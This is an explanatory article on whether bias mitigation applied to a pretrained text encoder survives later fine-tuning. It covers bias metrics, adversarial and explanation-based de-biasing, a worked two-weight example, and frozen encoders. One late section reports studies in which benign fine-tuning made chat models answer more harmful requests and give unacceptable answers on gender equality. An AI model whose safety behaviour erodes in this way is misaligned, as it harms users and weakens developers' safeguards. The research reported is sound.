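# Keeping Bias Mitigation in Place During Fine-Tuning: Frozen Encoders and L2-SP Regularisation

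## The two training stages and how bias is measured

Most text classifiers start from a language model that someone else has trained on a large body of text. A developer fine-tunes this model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Another team may then fine-tune the result again for its own purpose. If the first developer took steps to make the model treat groups of people more evenly (bias mitigation), the second round of fine-tuning may undo their effect.

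Suppose a company trains a hate speech classifier, and it flags the harmless sentence "I am a Muslim". The word "Muslim" appeared so often in hateful training examples that the classifier learned to treat it as evidence of hate. The company corrects this and publishes the corrected model. A second team downloads the model and fine-tunes it on posts from a different website, using only hate labels and doing no further work on bias. The new classifier may or may not flag "I am a Muslim" again. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020), the source of the example sentence, studied this situation.

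The original fault is common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. For "muslim", the figures were 0.20% and 0.10%. According to a guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, an early version of the comment-scoring service Perspective API gave "I am a lesbian" a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2.

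It helps to split such a model in two. The encoder, g, turns an input x into a vector of numbers, its representation. The head, h, is a small classifier that reads the vector and returns a decision. The whole model is then

f(x) = h(g(x)).

In the upstream stage, the first team trains an encoder and head together on its own data, with bias mitigation, then discards the head and passes on the encoder. The second team adds a new, untrained head and trains on its own data for the target task. An encoder trained with upstream mitigation is called a de-biased encoder, though the term is too strong. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) concede in a footnote that "debias" may be the wrong word, since some bias can remain.

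The second training stage can change a model's bias whether or not the first stage included mitigation, so experiments need a control. The usual control is vanilla transfer, which means training with the same two stages and the same data but no mitigation in either stage.

The second team could correct for bias while training on the target task (direct mitigation), and Jin and colleagues expect this to work best in most cases where it is possible. But a correction for dialect requires knowing which posts are in African American English, and a dataset labelled for hate does not record that. Someone also has to choose a fairness measure that suits the task and repeat the work for every new dataset. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to a vendor without knowing the vendor's plans.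 The vendor may want to discriminate, or may care only about accuracy, as the second team does in the hate-speech case. Upstream mitigation has still been recommended more than it has been tested, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both recommends it and asks for more research on it.

### Two ways to correct the upstream model

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested the obvious remedy of deleting group words from every text. They used posts from the social network Gab and a list of 25 words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". The classifier flagged fewer harmless news articles, but its recall, the share of hateful posts it caught, fell from about 67% to 60%. Whether a sentence about a group is hateful depends on what is said about the group, so deleting the group word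 removes part of the evidence.

Their alternative, explanation regularisation, leaves the word in the text and penalises the model for leaning on it. Let s(x) be the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". For each training text that contains a listed word w, the procedure computes the score twice, once on the full text and once with w masked out. The difference is the importance of the word:

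φ(w, x) = s(x) − s(x without w).

Training then minimises

task loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²,

where the sum runs over the listed words in the text and α sets the strength of the penalty. With invented numbers, if "I am a Muslim" scores 1.5 and the masked version scores −0.5, the importance is 2 and its square is 4. At α = 0.03, the value Jin and colleagues used for hate speech, the penalty adds 0.12 to the loss. The cheapest way for training to shrink that term is to make the score depend less on the word and more on its surroundings. A fuller version of the method averages φ over many alternative contexts, which a language model supplies, so that the penalty falls on what the word contributes by itself.

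With the penalty at α = 1.0, Kennedy and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 90% of the harmless news articles, compared with 78% without it. Recall did not drop, but precision fell from about 70% to 64%. The method also needs a list of words. Jin and colleagues compiled one for dialect bias from words typical of African American English, but found the method ineffective against gender bias.

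Adversarial de-biasing needs no word list. It needs a label a for each training text, giving the group that the text is about or that its author belongs to. A second classifier d, the adversary, reads the representation g(x) and tries to predict a. The two sides have opposed objectives:

- the adversary minimises loss(d(g(x)), a);
- the encoder and head minimise loss(h(g(x)), y) − λ · loss(d(g(x)), a),

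where y is the correct answer to the main task and λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary. The signs follow Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. The formula that Jin and colleagues print has them the wrong way round, so that the adversary would try to maximise its own error.

Many implementations train the encoder and adversary at the same time, with a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the training signal that comes back by −λ, which pushes the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead trained the encoder and head in the ordinary way first, then alternated between two epochs (passes through the data) for the adversary and two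 for the encoder and head, ten times over. They trained the encoder to bring the adversary's output to 0.5, equivalent to a random guess. On one Twitter dataset, this cut the share of harmless African American English tweets that the classifier called offensive from 20.9% to 17.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

The adversary's input matters for transfer. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary receives only the model's prediction. An encoder can pass that test while still carrying group information, provided that the head doesn't use it, and the second team doesn't receive that head. Madras and colleagues give the adversary the representation instead. They prove that, for any classifier built on a fixed representation, the best possible adversary's performance sets an upper limit on the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. This holds because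 an adversary could use the classifier's prediction as its guess about the group. If even the best adversary does no better than chance, every later classifier on the same representation gives positive predictions to both groups at the same rate.

The guarantee holds only for the best possible adversary, and adversaries in practice are weaker. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder until its adversary guessed the tweet author's race, inferred from dialect, with 49% accuracy, no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, and it reached 56%, or 59.7% on tweets not used in the training. An encoder de-biased this way still contains some of the information the method was meant to remove, and a new head can learn to use it.

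### False positives, true positives and harmless texts

A hate-speech classifier can err by flagging a harmless text (a false positive) or by missing a hateful one (a false negative). *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) points out that both errors can hurt the same people, since the first censors what they write and the second leaves them open to abuse. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hateful texts that it catches. A classifier satisfies equalised odds, a term from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), if both rates are the same for every group. The common measures of bias record how far a model is from this condition.

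Take an invented test set of 1,200 posts, of which 200 are hateful.

| Posts | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentioning "Muslim" | 40 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 80% |
| mentioning "Christian" | 12 | 8 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 60% |
| all others | 88 | 42 | 65 | 735 | 8% | 68% |
| total | 140 | 60 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 70% |

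The classifier is right about 87% of the posts, which sounds respectable, and it flags nearly a third of the harmless posts that mention Muslims. The false positive rate difference (FPRD) brings this out. In the form that Dixon and colleagues introduced, it adds up the distances between each group word's rate and the overall rate:

FPRD = Σ |FPR for the word − overall FPR|.

In this example, the sum is |30 − 10| + |5 − 10| = 25 percentage points, and lower is better. The TPR gap between the two groups is 80 − 60 = 20 points. Accuracy on harmless texts is one minus the false positive rate, so on the 200 harmless posts that mention either word it is 1 − 35/200, or 82.5%.

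Because FPRD is a sum, it grows with the length of the word list, so scores from studies with different lists are not comparable. It counts unusually few false positives for a group the same way as unusually many. It also depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Dixon and colleagues, and later Jin and colleagues, set the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A classifier that never flags anything has an FPRD of zero and perfect accuracy on harmless texts, so neither figure means much without a measure of how well the model classifies texts overall.

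Small samples are a worse problem. On a second Twitter dataset, Xia and colleagues saw the false positive rate for African American English go up after mitigation, from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the tweets in that dialect as toxic, which left 49 harmless ones in the test set, so a single tweet moved the rate by two points. For this reason researchers often turn to larger sets built for the purpose:

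- Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", half of them toxic.
- Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* texts that mention one of their 25 group words, and assumed that all of them were harmless.
- For dialect, Xia and colleagues used 20,000 tweets in African American English on the same assumption.

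Jin and colleagues checked part of the tweet set by hand and found that 93% of those tweets were clearly harmless. A perfect classifier might therefore score only about 93% on the set, so we could learn little from a difference of a point or two between models near that level.

True positive rates (TPRs) matter more where the positive answer is the one people want. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text. The TPR gap for an occupation is the share of its women that the classifier correctly identifies minus the share of its men. Such gaps can worsen an existing imbalance. If 20% of surgeons are women, and the classifier correctly identifies 60% of the women and 75% of the men, women make up under 17% of the surgeons it identifies. To get one number for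 all occupations, Jin and colleagues average the gaps, while *What's in a Name?* (2019) takes the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

All of these measures need a finished classifier, and they capture extrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's decisions on the target task. Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model's representations or word predictions. A standard test for it compares distances between word vectors to see, for instance, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. Tests like this don't need a target task, so ideally the first team could run one on its de-biased encoder and vouch for every model built on it.

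Older evidence suggests that intrinsic bias scores do not reliably predict extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) found much the same with 19 language models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. These results were partly due to mismatched measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the Goldfarb-Tarrant study with both tests aimed at the same bias, and found moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) but still little or none for hate-speech detection.

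Newer work on larger models is more mixed. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure of bias before and after adaptation and found correlations of at least 0.94 for gender bias, but they adapted their models with prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) instead trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has trouble repaying loans. Classifiers built on the altered models made fairer decisions in most settings, including after fine-tuning.

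*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports contrasting evidence from a test of eight recent models with Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, yet it scored otherwise identical applications almost the same. The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.2, though eight is too few to estimate it precisely. Both findings can be true, because reducing intrinsic bias may well help later decisions even if an intrinsic score poorly predicts what a particular classifier will do. The second team therefore has to measure extrinsic bias on its own task, after its own training.

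### Three ways to train on the target task

There are three ways to handle the de-biased encoder during fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning trains the encoder and the new head together, with no constraint on the encoder's weights. Freezing the encoder leaves only the new head to train. L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point") trains both, but adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the squared distance between the encoder's current weights and its starting weights. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, neither freezing nor L2-SP reliably left less bias than plain fine-tuning, though both seem like natural ways to preserve the first team's de-biasing.

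## Why fine-tuning can undo the mitigation

Bias can return during plain fine-tuning even though nobody on the second team intends the model to treat "Muslim" as evidence of hate. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a classifier reads two features of a post. The first, x₁, is +1 if the wording is hostile and −1 if it is mild. The second, x₂, is 1 if the post mentions a particular group and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of hate:

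p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The first team's mitigation has set w₂ to zero, so mentioning the group doesn't change the model's prediction. With w₁ = 1.39, the model gives every hostile post a probability of 80% and every mild post a probability of 20%.

The second team carries on training with logistic loss, the standard choice for yes-or-no labels. For a post x with label y (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless), one step of training adds

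−η(p − y)x

to the weights, where η is a small step size. Since p − y is a single number, the model's error on that post, every step is a multiple of x itself. After any number of steps, the total change is a sum of multiples of the training posts. The set of all such sums is the span of the data, and the weights cannot move in any direction outside it. The argument comes from Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, who used it to explain how a bias can outlast further training, but the algebra protects a mitigation equally well. If the target dataset has fewer examples than the model has features, some directions are certain to lie outside the span.

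If none of the second team's posts mentions the group, x₂ is always 0, so the second part of every step is 0 and w₂ stays where the first team left it. The feature has to be absent for this to hold, and being constant is not enough. If every post mentioned the group, x₂ would always be 1, and w₂ would drift up or down with the overall share of hateful posts.

Now suppose half of the posts mention the group, and those posts carry the "hateful" label more often than their wording alone would predict.

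| Posts | Number | Labelled hateful | Model's probability before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hostile, no mention of the group | 90 | 72 | 80% | 80% |
| mild, no mention of the group | 90 | 18 | 20% | 20% |
| hostile, mentions the group | 90 | 80 | 80% | 89% |
| mild, mentions the group | 90 | 30 | 20% | 33% |

Only the 180 posts that mention the group can change w₂. At the start, the model's probabilities for them add up to 72 + 18 = 90, but 110 of them are labelled as hate. The errors sum to −20, and because the update has a minus sign, w₂ increases. It stops increasing when the probabilities add up to 110, at w₂ = 0.69. The model now doubles the odds of hate whenever a post mentions the group. At a threshold of 30%, it would flag every mild post that mentions the group and no other mild post.

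The arithmetic is the same whether posts about the group really are hateful more often or the annotators merely labelled them that way. The mitigation would have stayed in place if the posts that mention the group had the hateful label at the same rates as the others, 72 and 18 out of 90. The errors would then have summed to zero, and w₂ would have stayed near its starting value.

### What carries over to deep networks

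An encoder such as the 2019 language model RoBERTa has many layers, most of which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. The change that one training example makes to such a matrix is again built from the layer's input, so the span rule holds for each layer at each step. At the bottom of the network, this means that if a word never occurs in the target data, its input embedding (the vector that represents the word when it enters the model) gets no training signal.

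The protection is weaker in the upper layers, where the inputs are dense vectors with overlapping features. "Muslim" and "Christian" have similar representations because people use the words in similar sentences, so training on posts about Christians changes weights that also process posts about Muslims. The inputs to the upper layers also shift as the lower layers train, so a direction that was outside the span at the first step may be inside it a thousand steps later. Early errors from the new head, which starts with random weights, can also disturb the encoder.

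The less welcome half of the example carries over better to deep networks. If using group information lowers the loss on the target data, and the encoder can still compute that information, the training objective favours bringing it back. Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial de-biasing usually leaves some of this information in the encoder. Only experiments can show how far a real model will move during a few passes through a real dataset.

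### Testing the bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough early experiments, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They called the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour on the target task the "bias transfer hypothesis". If this hypothesis holds, changing the amount of bias before fine-tuning should change the amount afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model.

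The first task was to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with pronouns removed. To measure bias before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they divided the true positive rate for she/her biographies by the rate for he/him biographies for each occupation. The second task was to detect toxic comments in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, they measured how negative the model's guesses were for the blank in sentences such as "[group] people are ___". After fine-tuning, they compared the false positive rate for comments mentioning each of 50 group terms with the overall rate.

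For the occupation task, they de-biased the model's embeddings with a method known as SentDebias. It finds a few directions v₁, v₂, … that capture gender in the embeddings and subtracts each embedding's component along them:

new h = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ.

At γ = 1, the standard setting, this removes the component. Steed and colleagues went as far as γ = 50, which replaces the component with one 49 times as large that points the other way, and −50, which adds bias. They also tried cruder changes on both tasks, adding random noise to the embeddings and replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining.

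Upstream bias changed as intended, but downstream bias barely changed. At every level of mitigation, the fine-tuned classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. The table gives the correlation, across occupations or group terms, between each altered model's biases and those of the unaltered model.

| Change to the model | Occupations, before fine-tuning | Occupations, after | Toxicity, before fine-tuning | Toxicity, after |
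|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentDebias at γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |
| uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| no pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence that the target data alone were enough to produce the disparities. A model trained only on those data ended up with almost the same pattern of occupational bias as one first pretrained on a large part of the web. The toxicity figure is harder to interpret, because the model without pretraining was a much worse classifier, with an accuracy of 67% compared with 94%. On that task, noise and random weights reduced the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

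The correlation of 0.96 means that largely the same occupations remain the most and least affected. It does not by itself show that the gaps stayed the same size, because it would be 1 even if mitigation had halved every gap. The evidence that they did stay the same size is the surgeon figure and the curves for individual occupations, which are close to flat across the whole range of γ.

Steed and colleagues then asked what does predict downstream bias. Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, which looks like transfer. But both could reflect a common cause, since the web pages used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning come from the same society. To separate the two, they fitted a regression of the form

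log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (upstream bias) + β₂ · (share of she/her biographies) + controls,

where the share is the proportion of an occupation's biographies in the target data that use she/her, and the controls cover the choice of test sentence and the version of the model.

For occupations, the target data mattered far more than upstream bias. A rise of ten percentage points in the she/her share was associated with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. Cutting the upstream gap by 0.3, as much as mitigation achieved for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% higher ratio. In the unaltered model, upstream bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in downstream bias, while upstream bias and the she/her share together explained 50%.

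For toxicity, upstream bias mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a ten-point rise in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. The two increases are in different units, so the figures don't clearly rank the two factors. The regression can't prove that the target data caused the bias, but its findings fit well with the result for the model that skipped pretraining.

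### Changing the target data instead

Balancing the target data did little to reduce the pretrained model's bias when Steed and colleagues tried it for occupations. They dropped biographies until each occupation had as many she/her as he/him examples, but the gaps for individual occupations hardly changed, and the pattern of bias correlated 0.94 with the pattern under the original data. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the equivalent change, equal labelling rates, kept w₂ at zero and would also have pulled a biased w₂ back down.

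The two-weight model is probably misleading here because it has only one group feature. A biography can reveal gender through words like "mother", the name of a college, or the achievements the writer chose to mention. Equalising the number of pronouns leaves all of these in place. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and also found that re-balancing had no effect. They then found the words whose representations were closest to those of "he" and "she", checked by hand that the words related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited texts, the pretrained model showed less bias in every occupation.

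The toxicity task was close to a test of the span argument in a real network. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned a group term from the target data, so that fine-tuning could teach the model nothing directly about those terms. The pretrained model kept its old biases, with a correlation of 0.93, and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. For a model with random starting weights, trained on the same comments, the correlation was only 0.09. The starting state therefore largely persists when the target data never mention a group. But a few mentions were enough to give the randomly initialised model the same biases as the pretrained one.

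That last result is discouraging for the second team in the hate-speech case, whose posts will almost certainly mention Muslims. But SentDebias only edits word embeddings, while the first team trains a whole encoder on a related task with a mitigation term in the objective. Jin and colleagues found that this kind of training can reduce bias on a later task. Steed and colleagues see no conflict, since on both accounts a round of fine-tuning can overwrite what was there before.

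### Bias that persists in large language models

Research on larger and newer models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, similar to "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late". In half the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

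In all four models, scores taken from raw word probabilities correlated across occupations at 0.94 or above with scores taken after turning each sentence into a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. Instructing the models to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny moved the scores up or down, but the correlation stayed at 0.92 or above.

Here too, the size of the bias can change a lot while the correlation stays high. When Mackraz and colleagues switched from raw probabilities to questions, the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22% to 10%, and the correlation was still 0.94. The model leaned towards the same gender for the same occupations, but less strongly.

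Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the more relevant comparison in *Bias after Prompting* is between the base versions of two models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers produce by fine-tuning the base model to follow requests. Sivakumar and colleagues found that bias in the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Average bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon, and the researchers suspect that the instruction data included some deliberate mitigation.

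They also extended the prompting test from gender to age, religion and other traits. The correlations ranged from at least 0.98 for age down to 0.42 for nationality, so the persistence is less uniform than the gender results suggest. They describe their findings as correlations and make no causal claims.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest study of this kind, examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. It scored each one by how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matching sentence that reversed the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a fully documented training history, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, around the time the model became competent at language. Bias then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and several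 rounds of fine-tuning.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. In a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then copied activations from a run without noise into the noisy run and measured how much of the preference returned. Activations from the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned model as its own did, and vice versa. Fine-tuning had apparently left the stereotypes in the same place and in much the same form. Their strength shifted a little, with the preference for occupational stereotypes rising by 14% in OLMo 2 and falling by 9% in Llama 3.2.

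### Why a mitigation may be easier to lose

None of these three studies tested whether a de-biased starting state survives fine-tuning, and the two-weight model shows that a biased starting state can survive fine-tuning when a de-biased one does not. When training on the same 360 posts as before starts from the biased weight, w₂ = 0.69, the model's probabilities already match the labels, so the errors cancel and the weight doesn't change. When training starts from the mitigated weight of zero, the same posts move the weight to 0.69, which undoes the mitigation.

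Real target data are likely to resemble those posts. Yahia and colleagues found that the stereotypes their models preferred tended to be the ones whose words occur together more often in the pretraining text. A second team that collects its data from the web will pick up many of the same associations. The original bias persists partly because these later data reinforce it, but they do not reinforce the mitigation. Mitigation also tends to involve far less training, perhaps a few epochs after pretraining on billions of words.

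Some direct evidence suggests that good behaviour added late in training can be fragile. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary tasks, without any harmful examples, raised the share of harmful requests they answered from 11.7% to 21.3% for Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% for Qwen 7B. These results concern safety rather than bias. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) covers both, and reports that harmless fine-tuning on programming tasks lowered the overall safety and fairness scores of instruction-tuned models.

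*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the sharpest rise. Before fine-tuning, several Llama and Qwen models gave unacceptable answers to between 0.6% and 3.4% of test questions on gender equality. Afterwards, the range was 29.2% to 51.1%, even though every training example was acceptable in its own setting. The researchers had chosen examples of behaviour that would be wrong if applied to the test questions, so ordinary data should do less damage. Even so, a second team could inspect each of its training examples, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still lose the mitigation.

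### De-biasing, fine-tuning and measuring again

Researchers could settle whether fine-tuning undoes mitigation in current models by de-biasing a language model, fine-tuning it on ordinary data, and measuring its decisions, but few have done so. Some instead de-bias the model after its other training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports less bias in question answering after de-biasing instruction-tuned models. This order avoids the problem, but whoever trains the model last must do the de-biasing.

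Arzaghi and colleagues applied mitigation before fine-tuning, which is the order that matters here. They first evened out the probabilities of "women" and "men" in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. They then fine-tuned each model, with no further mitigation, to predict employment, income or credit risk from short descriptions of people. On each of the three datasets, they used three measures of the gap between women and men to compare the mitigated model with one that had the same fine-tuning but no mitigation.

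The de-biased models came out fairer in 23 of the 27 comparisons. That is better than the results of Steed and colleagues would lead one to expect, and it suggests that at least part of a mitigation can survive. Most of the gains were small, however, next to the change that produced them:

| Model | Gap between "women" and "men" in the language model | Equalised odds gap, employment | Equalised odds gap, income | Equalised odds gap, credit |
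|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

In Llama, mitigation removed about 90% of the upstream gap, but the gap in employment predictions shrank by less than 4%. The credit figures vary the most, in both directions, and are the least reliable because that dataset is by far the smallest of the three.

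Arzaghi and colleagues tested whether the improvements could be due to chance by counting how many of the nine model-and-dataset pairs improved on each measure. Eight improved on equalised odds and eight on demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), giving p = 0.019 for each. Seven improved on the gap in accuracy, but this result was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.089). The test ignores the size of each change and treats the nine pairs as independent, although they share three models and three datasets.

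Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which may have helped the mitigation to last. LoRA freezes the model's existing weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. The finished classifier therefore still contained all the de-biased weights. Training could offset their effects but could not change the weights themselves, whereas plain fine-tuning could have.

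## Freezing the encoder

If the encoder's weights never change, fine-tuning cannot undo what the first team did to them. Freezing takes three steps:

1. Remove the upstream head and attach a new one, with random starting weights and one output for each class of the target task.
2. Switch off training for every weight in the encoder.
3. Train the head on the target data.

With the encoder frozen at g₀, the state in which the first team delivered it, only the head h is left to choose:

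minimise over h: Σ loss(h(g₀(x)), y).

Because g₀(x) doesn't change during training, the second team can compute it once for each text, store the vectors, and train the head on them. With a linear head, this is logistic regression on fixed features, which takes far less computation than training the encoder.

### Parts of the encoder that can still change

An encoder's output can change even when its weights are frozen. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, the layer calculates both figures from the current batch of examples and keeps running averages of them for later use. These averages are not weights, so they continue to update after the second team freezes the weights.

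Suppose a feature has the value 3 for some image. If its mean in the upstream data was 2 and its standard deviation 1, the layer returns (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If the mean and standard deviation then drift to 4 and 2 on the target data, the layer returns (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 for the same image. The encoder therefore no longer produces the representations to which the first team fitted its mitigation.

Salman and colleagues used ResNets, a family of image networks, and mention in a footnote that they froze the weights but not these averages. Their frozen encoders could therefore still adapt a little to the target data. To prevent this, the second team has to put the encoder in evaluation mode, so that each layer uses its stored averages without updating them.

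Language models such as RoBERTa avoid this problem because their layer normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation from each input separately and stores neither. However, dropout, which sets random features to zero during training, still adds noise to the vectors that the head receives unless the encoder is in evaluation mode. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can also keep shrinking the encoder's weights if the code sets their gradients to zero but leaves the weights in the optimiser. To check that the encoder hasn't changed, the team can run a few hundred texts through it in evaluation mode before and after training and confirm that the two sets of vectors are identical.

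### What freezing guarantees

Madras and colleagues proved this guarantee for the best possible adversary. If the representation is statistically independent of the group, the vectors for posts about Muslims have the same distribution as the vectors for all other posts. If a new head flags 12% of posts about Muslims, it also flags 12% of all other posts, whatever labels the second team used and however it trained the head.

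The argument needs a fixed representation, which is what freezing provides. Plain fine-tuning changes the vectors, and nothing then keeps their distributions equal.

Freezing the encoder also requires a mitigation method that acts on the representation. Explanation regularisation acts on the upstream head's score instead, so the encoder that the second team freezes may still represent the word "Muslim".

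Even methods that aim for independence only approximate it, and a small remaining difference can matter a great deal. If one feature is always 0.01 for one group and 0 for the other, a head whose score rises gently with that feature would treat the groups almost alike, but a head with a cut-off at 0.005 would separate them perfectly.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, put a number on this. Their method trains an encoder with a penalty on the distance covariance, D, between the group and the representation. D measures statistical dependence of any form and is zero only when the two are independent. For two groups that make up shares p and q of the data, they prove that

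difference in average score ≤ M/(2pq) · √D,

where M limits how sharply the head's score can vary from one vector to another. With groups of equal size the limit is 2M√D, and with a group that makes up 5% of the data it is about 10.5M√D, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. A yes-or-no decision jumps abruptly at its threshold, which adds a further term.

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar limit for linear heads. Its method sorts the features of a representation into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space", and passes only the Fair Space to the head. In tests on trained models, the limit was twice the actual gap on a census dataset and 14 times the actual gap on a dataset of criminal defendants whose smallest group made up 5%. If a first team published such a limit as a guarantee, the guarantee would be true but very loose.

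The promise also covers only data like the first team's, because whether independence holds depends on the texts as well as the encoder. Suppose people on the upstream website discussed the same range of topics whether or not they mentioned Muslims, while on the second team's website most posts that mention Muslims are about immigration and most others are about football. An encoder that represents topic, as any useful encoder will, now produces different vectors for the two groups of posts, although none of its weights have changed.

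### Equal positive rates and unequal errors

Perfect independence gives every group the same rate of positive predictions (demographic parity), which can conflict with giving every group the same error rates. If 40 of 100 posts that mention Muslims are hateful, and 10 of 100 posts that mention Christians are hateful, a head on an independent representation must still flag the same share of each set, such as 20%.

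Even if all 20 flags on the first set are correct, the classifier misses half of the hateful posts about Muslims. In the second set, it can catch all 10 hateful posts, but it must also flag 10 of the 90 harmless ones. At best, then, the overall error rates are 20% and 10%, which add up to 30%, the difference between the two sets' shares of hateful posts. This is an example of Zhao and Gordon's general rule, used by Shkabrii and colleagues, that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in positive prediction rates.

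They also tested mitigation on predicting from celebrity photographs whether a person is smiling, resampling the photographs so that the share of smiling people differed between women and men by 5 to 45 percentage points. As that difference grew, the reduction caused by mitigation rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points of average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

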